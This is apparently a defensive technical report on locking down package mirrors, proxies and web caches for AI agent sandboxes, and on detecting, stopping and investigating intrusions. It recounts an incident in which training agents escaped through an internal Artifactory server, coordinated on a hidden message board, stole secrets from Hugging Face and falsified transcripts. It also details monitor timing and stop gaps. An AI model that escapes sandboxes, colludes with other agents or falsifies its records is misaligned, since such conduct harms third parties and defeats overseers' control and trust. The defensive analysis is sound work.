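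In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe a filter for named registries that does look inside the encrypted connection. They built it while training groups of cooperating agents in 147 environments. Each sandbox gets an ordered list of rules on host, path and type of request, and any request that matches no rule is blocked. Setup often needs wider access than the agent does, so the environment starts under loose rules and switches to strict ones before the agent's first command. The switch also closes every connection opened under the loose rules, because an agent could otherwise keep using one that the strict rules would refuse.

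Even a perfectly confined registry can give away the answer to a task. Many coding tasks ask an agent to repair a bug that the real project fixed long ago, and the agent can get the later version from the registry. Zarov and colleagues found that the public package source for the Go programming language supplied such fixes, including through copies of the project under other owners' names. They had to block the task's own project and its copies before allowing other packages.

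Zarov and colleagues closed off routes to the solution one at a time. In one set of coding tasks, they removed the real fix from the project's version history, but in a later audit, 24 of 66 sessions had fetched the project or its fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, against 0.05 for the others. The researchers concluded that a countermeasure should guarantee the property the task needs, because agents moved to another route when one was blocked.

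A closed network has drawbacks for research, but it partly makes up for them because an open network inflates scores. *Arctic-SWE* cites an audit by the software company Cursor of agents on SWE-bench Pro, a set of bug-repair tasks. Removing version history and restricting the network lowered one leading model's score from 87.1% to 73.0%.

Limiting a proxy still hinders some work. In *VulnBump* (2026), agents have to replace vulnerable packages with safe versions without breaking the project, so they need the registries. *VulnBump* blocks GitHub, where an agent could find the eventual fix, and supplies in advance some build files that normally come from there. Two projects could not be set up without GitHub, so they are exempt from the block. Such exceptions accumulate, and each one adds an entry to the reach map.

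Built-in packages are downloaded before any agent is present. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) tells people preparing tasks to write a setup script that installs every tool while the image is built, with the network on, and fills the package managers' local caches. An agent can then run an ordinary install command offline. But somebody must predict which packages the agent will want. *Readie* (2026), a study of fast sandboxes, recorded the packages used in 6,833 agent sessions and found that agents kept asking for new ones after their first step, because each step depended on the output of the one before.

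A frozen package mirror or built-in packages seem the right default for agents that are good at finding software flaws, especially when the usual safeguards are off. This restriction has little effect on coding tasks with known dependencies. The case for allowing access to named registries is stronger for work such as open-ended data analysis, but not on infrastructure that also runs cybersecurity evaluations.

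### When an internal mirror is really a proxy

After the intrusion, OpenHands, which sells a platform for coding agents, advised teams in *Agent Sandboxing* to copy the packages they need into an internal Artifactory or a similar product. The advice is good if the copy is complete and the server cannot fetch anything else. However, according to OpenAI's report, its sandboxes already used internal package mirrors, including Artifactory.

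"Mirror" can mean either a fixed copy of a package repository or a service that fetches whatever packages it lacks. JFrog's manual warns that the usual Artifactory arrangement "acts as a proxy, not as a mirror". Requesting an obscure public package from inside a sandbox, one that nobody has requested before, shows which kind a server is. If the package arrives, the server fetches on request, and an agent that finds a flaw in the server may be able to reach the internet through it.

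Artifactory has an "Offline" setting that makes it serve only stored files and fetch nothing new. Turning it on helps, but the setting is part of the program that the agents took over, and an administrator can probably turn it off again. The firewall around the mirror must therefore block the mirror's outbound connections regardless of the mirror's own settings, and the team must test the firewall too. *Sandman* reports that, in a live check of its engineers' own sandbox service, all six sandboxes labelled as having no outbound access could reach the internet. Only one version of the software included the component that enforced the label.

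OpenHands also writes that if such a registry is compromised, the agent fails but does not escape. That is true only of escape through the internet connection, and only if the firewall holds. The agents' route from Artifactory into OpenAI's cluster on 19 July didn't depend on Artifactory's ability to fetch packages, so a frozen mirror still needs the isolation described earlier for any service that agents can contact.

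The mirror can also be a much simpler program. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026), which concerns software packages for robots, describes a registry of about 265 lines of code that only stores and returns files and never replaces a published version. The machine that installs a package checks its signature, so an intruder who controls the registry cannot get a forged package past a strict check. A sandbox mirror can also leave out the upload function. An agent that administers its own sandbox can switch off the signature check there, but this harms only that sandbox, so the check matters most on hosts and target machines that the agent does not control.

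The mirror gets its packages from a separate machine, the builder, which has internet access and which no sandbox can contact. The builder downloads the chosen packages, checks them and writes them to a read-only disk image. The mirror starts from that image and cannot contact the builder. For each refresh, the team starts a new mirror from a new image and deletes the old mirror, along with anything an agent changed on it.

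### Hardening a proxy that has to stay

Some teams will keep a live proxy, at least for a while. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) recommends treating any internal service that untrusted code can contact as if it were exposed to the internet. GitLab sells a platform for building software, and its advice draws on the same problem in machines that run automated builds. Four of the seven measures below are not on GitLab's list.

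- Block the administrative and token routes. A client that installs packages only downloads files, so it has no reason to contact the proxy's configuration pages or the function that renews tokens. A separate gateway in front of the proxy should refuse these requests, because the proxy's own permission checks may be what fails.
- Limit the proxy's own egress to the registries it serves, using a firewall the proxy cannot change. If the proxy then has a request forgery flaw, the flaw exposes a few registries instead of the whole internet. The filter should check host names as well as numeric addresses, because many unrelated sites can share one address. It should also refuse names that lead to internal addresses, as the filter in *Who Grades the Agent?* does.
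- Run one instance per run, or at least one per trust level, so that a cybersecurity evaluation never shares a proxy with ordinary training. On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation, running on a different model, found a stolen signing key that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory's cache. They used it to become administrators again.
- Leave no shared storage that sandboxes can change. Separate instances do not achieve this alone, since a single run can contain thousands of agents, all using the same instance. The proxy should serve files from a read-only store, and agents should not be able to list what others have requested.
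- Pin hashes, which means recording the hash of every approved package and image outside the proxy and refusing anything that doesn't match. Machines should ask for a container image by its hash instead of its name. The false CyberGym image would then have failed the check, whichever flaw had put it in the cache.
- Wait before admitting new releases. The package that Claude Mythos 5 published stayed on the registry for about an hour, so a delay of even one day would have kept it out. Pinning can't replace the delay, because a team that records the hash of a malicious release has only pinned the malicious release. The delay should not apply to security updates for the proxy itself.
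- Raise an alert when traffic doesn't look like a build client's. GitLab describes normal traffic as short connections, small downloads and requests that mostly succeed. It suggests alerts for connections that stay open, large amounts of data moving outwards, runs of requests for packages that don't exist, and any call to an administrative route. Agents guess package names wrongly more often than build scripts do, so the threshold for missing packages probably needs some tuning.

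Limiting egress should come first because it protects against unreported flaws. Blocking known routes is easier but protects less. When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, it blocked the vulnerable routes, restricted the types of request agents could make and removed the shared credential from new workloads. But the service kept its internet connection, and agents soon got out through it again.

Allowing only read requests stops agents from publishing packages, but it does little against a request forgery flaw, since the one INCIBE describes needed only read access. Protection against that kind of flaw has to come from limiting the connections the proxy itself can make.

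### The web cache

A web cache works like a package proxy for web pages and has the same weaknesses. In the May episode, OpenAI's agents used the company's web cache to set up the relay program, create a private dataset on Hugging Face, and apply for access to two restricted benchmark datasets. The cache was meant for reading, but it let them submit forms and make changes under other people's accounts.

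The ranking of supply methods also applies to web pages. Live browsing of any site is the most exposed option, and a fixed collection of saved pages is the least. A cache falls in between if it fetches live pages only from named sites, removes credentials from requests, and refuses uploads and logins. It can still leak data, because a web address can contain data and the site's owner receives the address of every page requested. Each trust level should have its own cache instance, with no connection to internal services and no way for agents to see one another's requests.

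Saved pages suit questions with a fixed answer, as long as someone removes the pages that contain the answer. For a benchmark built from public material, this means excluding its website, its copies and any page that discusses its solutions. Saved pages don't work for tasks about current events or tasks that use interactive sites.

A company that sells access to a model may also offer web search or code execution on its own servers. The model can then reach the web without its traffic passing through the sandbox's network or a local cache. *Who Grades the Agent?* handles this with a relay that holds the credentials and, by default, forwards only requests for the model's output. The relay also blocks access to file storage on the company's shared account, where one run could otherwise leave files for another.

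### Turning 1,000 dependency lists into a frozen mirror

Suppose a team has 1,000 tasks that ask an agent to repair a bug in a Python project, each with a list of the packages it needs. If each task needs 40 packages, including dependencies, the lists contain 40,000 entries in total. Many tasks use the same libraries, so there might be only 6,000 different package versions. At an average of 10 megabytes each, they would take up about 60 gigabytes, so the whole mirror would fit on one disk.

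The builder turns each list into exact versions and hashes. It considers only releases that existed on the date of the original bug, because a later release may contain the fix or not work with the old code. It then downloads the files, rejects any release less than two weeks old and writes the disk image.

Next, the team runs each task's reference solution twice, in sandboxes with no agent. One run has internet access, and the other has only the mirror. If the solution works with the internet but fails with only the mirror, the isolation caused the failure. If it fails both times, the task was already broken.

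*Arctic-SWE* provides rates for this step from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 such tasks. Nine tasks had reference tests that needed the live internet, so they were solvable with network access but timed out in every offline run. Another eight had unrelated defects, such as a reference solution that failed its own tests. At those rates, a set of 1,000 tasks would include 18 that need the internet and 16 with other defects.

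We also assume that 2% of the lists no longer work, because someone has withdrawn a version or the requirements conflict, and that 3% of the tasks conflict with another task. For example, one task may be to repair version 2.1 of a library while another needs version 2.2, which contains the repair. If the tasks share a mirror, the agent doing the first task could install 2.2 and copy the answer. We assume that no task has more than one problem.

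| Problem | Tasks | What the team does | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 916 | Uses the mirror | 916 | 0 |
| The package list no longer works | 20 | Finds versions by hand that run the reference solution | 15 | 5 |
| The mirror contains the answer | 30 | Builds the packages into the task's own image and removes its access to the mirror | 30 | 0 |
| The test needs the live internet | 18 | Runs a local copy of the outside service | 12 | 6 |
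| Broken with or without the internet | 16 | Drops the task | 0 | 16 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 973 | 27 |

The numbers of tasks rescued are also guesses, though the number for local copies has some basis. The nine tests in SWE-bench Verified sent files or login details to a public testing server, posted text to a public site or checked that links worked. A team can run its own testing server inside the sandbox. Tests that check links are harder to support because they depend on outside pages that may have changed.

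Only six of the 27 dropped tasks are lost because the sandbox is offline, since the other 21 would have failed with a live proxy too. The real loss could easily be larger, because SWE-bench Verified is carefully checked and a freshly collected set of tasks would contain more unexpected problems. If ten times as many tests needed the internet and the team could rescue the same two thirds, it would lose 60 tasks, or 6%.

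Even when the reference solution passes, an agent may lack packages it needs, as the sessions in *Readie* show. It may try a different approach that requires another library. The team can search old transcripts for packages that agents often installed and add those in advance. When an agent requests a package that the mirror lacks, the mirror should refuse at once and give the reason, as Zarov and colleagues' filter does, so that the agent's tools don't hang.

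The mirror logs each request it refuses, and a person decides which packages to add at the next refresh. If packages were added automatically, agents could again choose what a machine with internet access downloads, including a package that another agent had published.

Some package requests will never succeed. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) uses test tasks in which a required package exists only on a private server that the agent cannot reach. As its title suggests, an agent may invent a substitute. Agents need a way to report that a package is missing and end the attempt without a score. Otherwise the training process counts a fault in the mirror as the model's failure, or rewards the agent for hiding it.

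## Noticing an intrusion and stopping the run

OpenAI's agents held administrator accounts on Artifactory for nearly nine days before responders found them. The investigation began because the agents' heavy use had crashed the service, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Any team that runs capable agents should expect a control to fail at some point, and needs to notice quickly and stop the run when it does.

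### Signals in a place where odd behaviour is normal

In a training cluster, the most useful signals of an intrusion are those that rarely have an innocent cause. A program that tries one address after another on an ordinary office network is probably hostile, but agents in training routinely do strange things, and in a cybersecurity evaluation their task is to attack something.

| Signal | Usual innocent cause | In the OpenAI intrusion |
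|---|---|---|
| Refused outbound request | A build script tries to contact a website | An agent's direct connection attempt on 9 July |
| Unexpected write to a shared service | An agent saves a test file | The first file on 20 April, then notes from 12 May |
| Port sweep (trying many network ports to see which respond) | An agent looks for its assigned target | The alert of 27 June |
| Unusual identity call (a request about accounts or permissions) | An engineer deploys something new | The alert of 19 July |
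| New administrator account | Almost none, if staff follow a fixed procedure | Two on 26 June, which responders found on 5 July |
| Use of a decoy credential | Almost none | OpenAI announced decoys only afterwards |

The last two rows are the easiest to act on. A small program could compare Artifactory's administrators with an approved list every few minutes, and would have raised an alarm on the evening of 26 June. Decoys can include credentials that no task needs. OpenAI's agents tried credentials wherever they found them, so a few fake ones planted on Artifactory would probably have caught an agent early.

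Other signals are useful only in some places. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, matched the stages of the Hugging Face breach to detection rules. It recommends watching for a server program starting a command line, something collecting credentials, someone using those credentials, or a process contacting an unusual destination. The first signal is useless in an agent's sandbox, where command lines start constantly, but useful on a package server, which has little reason to start one. Agents were running commands on Artifactory, a package server, from 29 June, and a sensor on its host could have detected this.

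Machine identities, the accounts that programs use, are also easier to watch than the agents. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises looking for machine identities that behave like a very fast, tireless person. A package proxy's identity normally makes the same few requests every day, so anything else stands out. The 19 July alert was of this kind.

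### Adding up small events

A monitor that examines each agent separately will miss an attack split among several agents. On 11 July, one agent obtained secrets from a Hugging Face server, agents posted them on the message board, and an agent in a separate evaluation used them, so each transcript contained only part of the attack.

Suppose a run has 5,000 agents, and the firewall normally refuses at least one request from 2% of them. A single refusal deserves a low score because about 100 agents will have one. If the agents are independent, chance would rarely push that total above 130. If 200 agents have refusals, something has changed, even though no individual agent looks worse than before. The cause may still be harmless, such as a new task whose tests contact a website, but then most of the refusals will involve the same task and address.

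The monitor can combine rarer events directly by adding their scores. Suppose writing a file to an unused folder scores 2 points, another agent reading that file scores 1, a port sweep scores 3 and an odd token request scores 3, and the monitor pages a responder when the total reaches 8. If four agents each do one of these things, no agent scores above 3, but the total for the package service they all touched is 9. The monitor must therefore group events by what they share, such as a service, credential, file or destination. It should also keep the totals after a run ends, because many separate runs contributed to the message board, and the first file appeared on Artifactory five weeks before agents first got indirect internet access.

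Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security logs and separate real signals from noise, and correlating several of these signals revealed the compromise. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last recorded action came at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. That was about 46 hours after the agents' first command on a production server, and too late to protect the credentials and source code. Much of the breach took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that some signals had not received prompt attention.

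### What people knew in May and June

Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and several cases of unauthorised internet access. OpenAI has not named the team or explained what it did with the information. The team could easily have treated this as a training problem. OpenAI describes cheating on tasks as a constant problem, though it had already fixed most known forms, and the agents on the board had been asking for files they needed. OpenAI later acknowledged that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents. A researcher who sees a model cheat normally corrects the training and has little reason to call the security team.

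On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted the security staff to a port sweep inside the research environment. They traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

This is understandable, because scanning is normal in ExploitGym and OpenAI had switched off the classifiers on purpose. The activity the responders had traced was inside the research environment, and the sandboxes had no direct internet access. The responders apparently did not know that agents had become administrators of Artifactory the evening before, and there is no sign that they knew what the other team had seen in May.

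Even so, the advice was wrong given the information they had. They seem to have judged whether the agents were behaving unusually for a hacking test, but it would have been more useful to check whether the agents had touched anything outside their task. Artifactory was not a target in the benchmark, and the responders had already found that agents were using it to reach other systems.

When OpenAI repaired Artifactory on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of the message board and its significance, although someone in the company had known about the board for about 40 days.

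OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that OpenAI's monitoring had been inadequate, since the company learned of the breach only about a week after it happened. Hindsight makes the choice look easier than it was. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts in those weeks were harmless, so it is difficult to tell how much the two warnings stood out.

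### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The third major warning at OpenAI, the identity alert of 19 July, came after the Hugging Face breach. Responders did not yet connect the alert with Hugging Face, although two days earlier OpenAI had asked the company, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

| Time (UTC) | Since the alert | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | 0:00 | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
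| 14:43 | 2:40 | Agents steal tokens for the system that builds and deploys software, and read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | 3:56 | Agents become administrators of the host machine |
| 16:35 | 4:32 | Agents start a program with full privileges on the cluster |
| 16:48 | 4:45 | An agent creates a new Artifactory administrator account |
| 17:00 | 4:57 | An agent has taken over connections that other agents use in the evaluation |
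| 17:34 | 5:31 | An agent completes the task it was set |
| 17:37 | 5:34 | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |

When the alert fired, the agents controlled Artifactory but not yet its host or the cluster. They gained control of both in the 5 hours and 34 minutes before responders began to stop the runs. The 956 secrets included Artifactory's master keys and credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, which could help an intruder interfere with monitoring.

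OpenAI has not explained how the responders spent this time. They probably spent part of it working out who was responsible, because the suspicious calls used Artifactory's identities, which did not directly identify the run behind them. It was also a Sunday, and the alerts of 27 June and 5 July fell on weekends too, so the people on call must be able to act without waiting for Monday.

OpenAI took much longer to stop every run than to begin stopping them. It did not fully block new ExploitGym launches until 20 July. At 00:55 that day, responders deleted the new administrator account, eight hours after an agent had created it. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down every workload that used the family of internal models involved, but on 29 July it found another version of the model still running, with little traffic. To find and stop every affected run, a team needs a current list of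 all runs and the model each one uses.

### How fast a stop has to be

A stop takes effect only after a monitor checks the activity, the alert reaches someone, that person decides what to do, and the system carries out the decision. Together, these steps have to take less time than an intruder needs to get something the team cannot easily take back.

At Hugging Face, the agents went from a command in one pod (a small group of containers that run together) to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. A team that took 12 hours to respond would still lose almost everything. The agents had collected cloud credentials from several servers 1 hour and 51 minutes after their first command, and they had a key to the company's private network after 4 hours and 11 minutes. On 19 July, they read OpenAI's stored secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert. Once agents have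 copied credentials, stopping the run is not enough, because other agents may have them too.

The run therefore has to be stopped before the first credentials are stolen, which leaves less than two hours. Stopping it within an hour of the first visible sign gives some margin for delays. OpenAI's current targets come close to this. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting a problem, and it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule it a false alarm within another 30 minutes. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the company is also moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart for its most advanced training runs. If every step took the full time allowed, the run would stop after about an hour and a half. At Hugging Face, the first cloud credentials were stolen only 20 minutes after that point.

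That would still be too slow for the fastest step in the breach. On 11 July the agents posted Hugging Face's secrets to their message board 26 minutes after a server first disclosed them. In September 2026 an OpenAI model reached the live internet from an environment meant to be isolated. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. At that speed, a person responding to the July breach would have had eight minutes to decide before the secrets were posted. For the clearest violations, such as a sandbox reaching the internet when it shouldn't, an automatic stop seems better, with a person deciding afterwards whether to resume.

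These times come from July 2026 models, and later models will probably be faster. The agents averaged roughly 160 actions an hour over the four and a half days that Hugging Face recorded, but most of the actions happened in a single day.

### Who may stop a run, and how

The person on call should be able to stop any run without approval from the researchers who own it, because those researchers also want their results. Responders should still ask them what the task requires. Restarting should need more authority than stopping, because a mistaken restart can let the intruder back in, while a mistaken stop usually wastes some hours of computing. After the incident, OpenAI said it would clarify who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected companies and approve a restoration. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page.

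Responders need a switch that can stop runs by task, by model or by individual workload, because they often know only one of these at first. Two models took part in the Hugging Face breach, so stopping runs by model would have missed some of the agents unless responders had already identified both. Stopping them by task would have halted both models on ExploitGym, but not the training runs in May, which used other tasks.

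OpenAI now has such a switch for its research systems. *Control Room* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a central service that tracks these workloads and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Control Room gives each job an identifier, and every research job that uses agents must have an approved safety case, a written argument that it is safe to run. Each time a job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether Control Room still authorises that job. A monitor can order a stop directly. If Control Room itself fails, the software refuses every request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache of recent authorisations, and OpenAI is trying to remove the delay.

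The check runs beside the model, which agents generally need to produce their next action. Research code varies between projects and changes often, so if each project had its own stop mechanism, some would be broken, and an agent that controlled its environment might be able to disable the one there.

However, CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the job's own process may continue after its authorisation ends. The same goes for anything the agents have already started elsewhere. On Hugging Face's servers, agents left a script that checked for new commands every five seconds, and cutting off the model would not have removed it. The full procedure therefore needs several steps:

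1. Stop the model's output for the affected runs, and for related runs if the source is unclear.
2. Freeze the sandboxes and cut their network connections from outside, so that running programs cannot keep working.
3. Disconnect any shared service the agents may have controlled, including its route to the internet.
4. Block new launches of the same task or model, since a scheduler may restart a failed job automatically.
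5. Copy the evidence, then delete accounts, programs and files.

Isolating a machine stops an intruder about as well as deleting it, and preserves the record for investigators. Agents may also delete evidence themselves. OpenAI's timeline includes a clean-up of agent-created pods and disks at 17:11 on 19 July, 26 minutes before the stop began, but does not identify who did it. The next day, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used as message boards. OpenAI was right to disable them rather than delete them immediately.

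The third step matters because stopping one run may not stop an intrusion. The agents that found the stolen signing key in Artifactory's cache on 19 July belonged to a separate run and couldn't have reached it if Artifactory had been disconnected.

### What false alarms cost

A rule that pauses a run whenever staff are unsure will often pause harmless runs. Suppose a one-hour pause wastes $50,000 of computing, and letting a real intrusion continue costs $10 million. Pausing is then cheaper whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds about one in 200. But pausing for 100 alerts a week would cost $5 million a week, and staff would probably start dismissing alerts. The rule is affordable only if something filters out most false alarms first. It also helps if a paused run can continue from where it stopped.

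OpenAI filters alerts in layers. Simple classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity and are set to flag too much. They also pass on a random 5% of unflagged activity, in case they missed something. Another model then reviews the agent's recent reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent examines the remaining alerts. For sensitive work, OpenAI also compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person. For its most advanced training runs, OpenAI skips the classifiers and starts with the reviewing model.

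OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the models it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI has not published how many stops turned out to be unnecessary, so nobody outside the company can calculate the full overhead.

Stopping a run late delays training more than pausing it by mistake. In August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its environments, and many other workloads were still waiting for upgrades. Two weeks is as long as 672 half-hour pauses. Some of that work would have been necessary anyway, but a few mistaken pauses in June would have delayed training much less.

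OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier pause, during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that previous tests had missed, so the company paused access and used the failures to design new tests. Staff were watching that model, and they could withdraw it without abandoning a benchmark. thezvi, in *openai shares some alignment problems*, welcomed the pause but warned that a developer who keeps fixing one problem at a time is sitting on a time bomb. The same objection applies to a security team that stops a run, closes one flaw and starts again.

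### What OpenAI monitors now

OpenAI was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour on the cybersecurity evaluations where the July escape began. By August its 30-minute rule covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it soon extended the rule to all use of its Astra models with tools. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a wider system that monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, all internal use of its coding agent, Codex, and most workloads of models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats monitoring as one of several methods, each of which has limitations.

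In August, OpenAI claimed that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. In October, after replaying the agents' recorded behaviour through its current monitors, it reported that the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. These figures are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own timeline, in which agents reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, about 76 hours before a Hugging Face server first disclosed its secrets. They fit better with the night of 9 July, when an agent whose direct connection had failed got out through Artifactory. If the replay began then, it doesn't show whether the monitors would have caught the earlier escape.

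The replay is decent evidence that the current system would detect this particular intrusion. It is weaker evidence about a new one, because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying the incident. It also tests only whether the system raises an alert, not whether responders stop the run. On 27 June, responders within the company received an alert and correctly identified the run and what its agents were doing, but they let it continue.

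The 30-minute rule might not have changed that outcome, since it requires a pause only when staff can't show that an alert is a false alarm. The June responders knew that the activity was real and judged it acceptable. OpenAI is therefore also writing a list of behaviours that require escalation whatever the explanation, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The agents' use of Artifactory on 27 June would have required escalation under such a list.

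## Preserving evidence and reconstructing what the agents did

The Artifactory storage that OpenAI's responders preserved on 5 July held weeks of messages between agents, but the leaders of the response did not yet know the messages were there. Preserved evidence is useful only if somebody reads it before deciding what to repair, because a team that doesn't know what the agents did can't tell whether the flaw it has found is the only one they used.

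### What to copy first

SP 800-86, NIST's 2006 guide to forensic techniques, advises investigators to start with the evidence that will vanish soonest. On a running machine, that means collecting network connections, login sessions and the contents of memory first, then running processes and open files. Data on disk can wait because it survives a restart. SP 800-61 Revision 3, NIST's 2025 guide to incident response, has no such step-by-step instructions, but it recommends that teams record what their investigators do and preserve the integrity and origin of the data.

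A training cluster has more to lose, because many of its machines exist only for one task.

| Evidence | When it disappears | How to capture it |
|---|---|---|
| A sandbox's memory and open connections | When the sandbox stops | Pause it and copy the memory from the host |
| A sandbox's files | When the scheduler deletes or resets it | Copy its disk, or at least the changed files |
| Cluster events, such as which program started where | After an hour, by default, in Kubernetes | Send them elsewhere continuously |
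| Storage of a shared service | When someone rebuilds the service, or an agent alters it | Disconnect the service and copy the storage |
| Network and identity logs | At the end of the retention period | Export them and suspend deletion |
| Files on outside services | When the account's owner or an agent deletes them | Copy them and ask the provider to keep its records |

Once the sandboxes are frozen and disconnected, the work goes in this order:

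1. Stop the scheduler from deleting, resetting or reusing anything the run touched.
2. Copy memory and lists of open connections, then the files of running containers.
3. Copy the disks, databases and caches of the shared services.
4. Export the logs to storage that the agents could never write to.
5. Record a hash of each copy, along with who made it, when, and from which machine.
6. Only then delete accounts, rebuild machines and restart services.

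A run with 5,000 sandboxes and 4 gigabytes of memory in each has 20 terabytes to copy, which takes about half an hour at 10 gigabytes a second. A team without enough spare storage can start with the sandboxes that contacted the compromised service. Either way, the team shouldn't wait until it is ready to copy the memory to freeze the sandboxes.

Deleting single-use machines prevents an intruder from keeping access to them, but it also destroys evidence, so a team that uses them has to send records out of each sandbox while it is running. Investigators should also copy evidence from the host or the storage system, because an agent with administrator access to a machine may have changed the tools on it.

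Log storage needs its own account and credentials, and it should accept new records but refuse changes and deletions. Investigators can't fully trust the logs if stolen credentials, such as the monitoring credentials that agents read on 19 July, can alter old records.

A matching hash proves that a copy hasn't changed since someone computed the hash, but not that the original was accurate. Wijk and colleagues studied a copy of the message board that OpenAI collected on 20 July, a day after agents became administrators of the cluster that ran Artifactory. They saw agents try to edit or delete messages, but none succeeded, and they think it unlikely that anyone altered the board much. But they had no transcripts from 19 July, when altering it would have been easiest.

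OpenAI preserved the files that agents had left in an outside storage account before removing them from public view. Speed matters more when files are public, because anyone can copy the stolen data until the files are removed. OpenAI also terminated six pods that agents had created, and it wiped and reinstalled the hosts it knew they had compromised. It does not mention copying the memory of those machines first. If it didn't copy the memory, nobody can now examine the programs that were running there.

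### Records that only agents leave

An agent's reasoning text is often the best evidence of why it acted, and human intruders rarely leave anything similar. Wijk and colleagues found agents that recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because they believed the board's research into cheating would be useful and were inclined to help other agents. Server logs could not have recorded these motives. Reasoning text is weaker evidence of what the agent did, since an agent may believe it has stolen a file when the copy failed. The text may also differ from what actually drives the model's behaviour.

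The tool-call log records each command and its result. Messages between agents connect transcripts that otherwise look unrelated, but the sender names are unreliable. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. Agents then began signing messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day at least 19 of them had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. An investigator therefore has to trace each important message to the transcript of the agent that wrote it.

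Tracing messages is also a good way to check for missing transcripts. Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and searched their transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity in the relevant week. Investigators who can trace all 100 messages in such a sample can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the messages came from agents whose transcripts they lack. This test can't find agents that only read the board or used another channel, and Wijk and colleagues saw agents exchanging files through outside services.

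The model, its prompts, the sandbox image and the run's settings are evidence too, because nobody can rerun the task without them. OpenAI moved the internal model to restricted storage instead of destroying it, which kept it available for later study. But the outside investigators could not use it in August, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either.

### Checking transcripts against other logs

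According to Wijk and colleagues, at least 20% of OpenAI's agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records, and earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. These agents wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained each answer. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain results that an agent falsified. In one of them, a command appears to have returned a different word from the one it should have printed.

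The falsified results that Wijk and colleagues found were all small tests and easy to spot. They could not rule out subtler cases, but they argue that an agent able to hide everything would probably have left some partly successful attempts, and they saw none. But their search missed some known tampering, including tampering by the agent that started the main board.

OpenAI itself, however, wrote that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both findings could be correct, since a logging system can faithfully copy a result that an agent has already falsified. The distinction hardly matters to an investigator, because the transcript is still wrong about what the command did. OpenAI found little evidence that agents were trying to deceive human reviewers, but a record altered to fool a grader also misleads the people who read it.

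Investigators therefore need records from outside the sandbox. They can compare a transcript with

- the host's record of which programs started;
- the network gateway's record of connections and the amount of data sent;
- the shared service's record of requests and new files;
- the model server's record of what the model wrote.

If a transcript contains only a command to wait for a minute, but the gateway recorded 200 megabytes leaving the sandbox, the transcript is incomplete or false. It makes sense to check every action that matters to the conclusions against the logs, plus a random sample of ordinary ones. The logs must show which sandbox each entry came from.

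They also need a common clock. The transcripts that OpenAI supplied had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because a sandbox reset could remove the latest entries. A team can avoid both problems by sending each entry out of the sandbox as soon as it is complete, timestamped by a clock that the agent doesn't control.

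### How Hugging Face reconstructed the breach

Hugging Face had no transcripts and at first did not know which model it was dealing with. It had its own servers' logs, and while shutting the agents out, it retrieved some of their logs from the outside machine they had used as a base. According to the summary in Schneier on Security, Hugging Face matched these log entries to commands and to its own records from the servers that process datasets. It recovered about 17,600 actions and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters of related actions.

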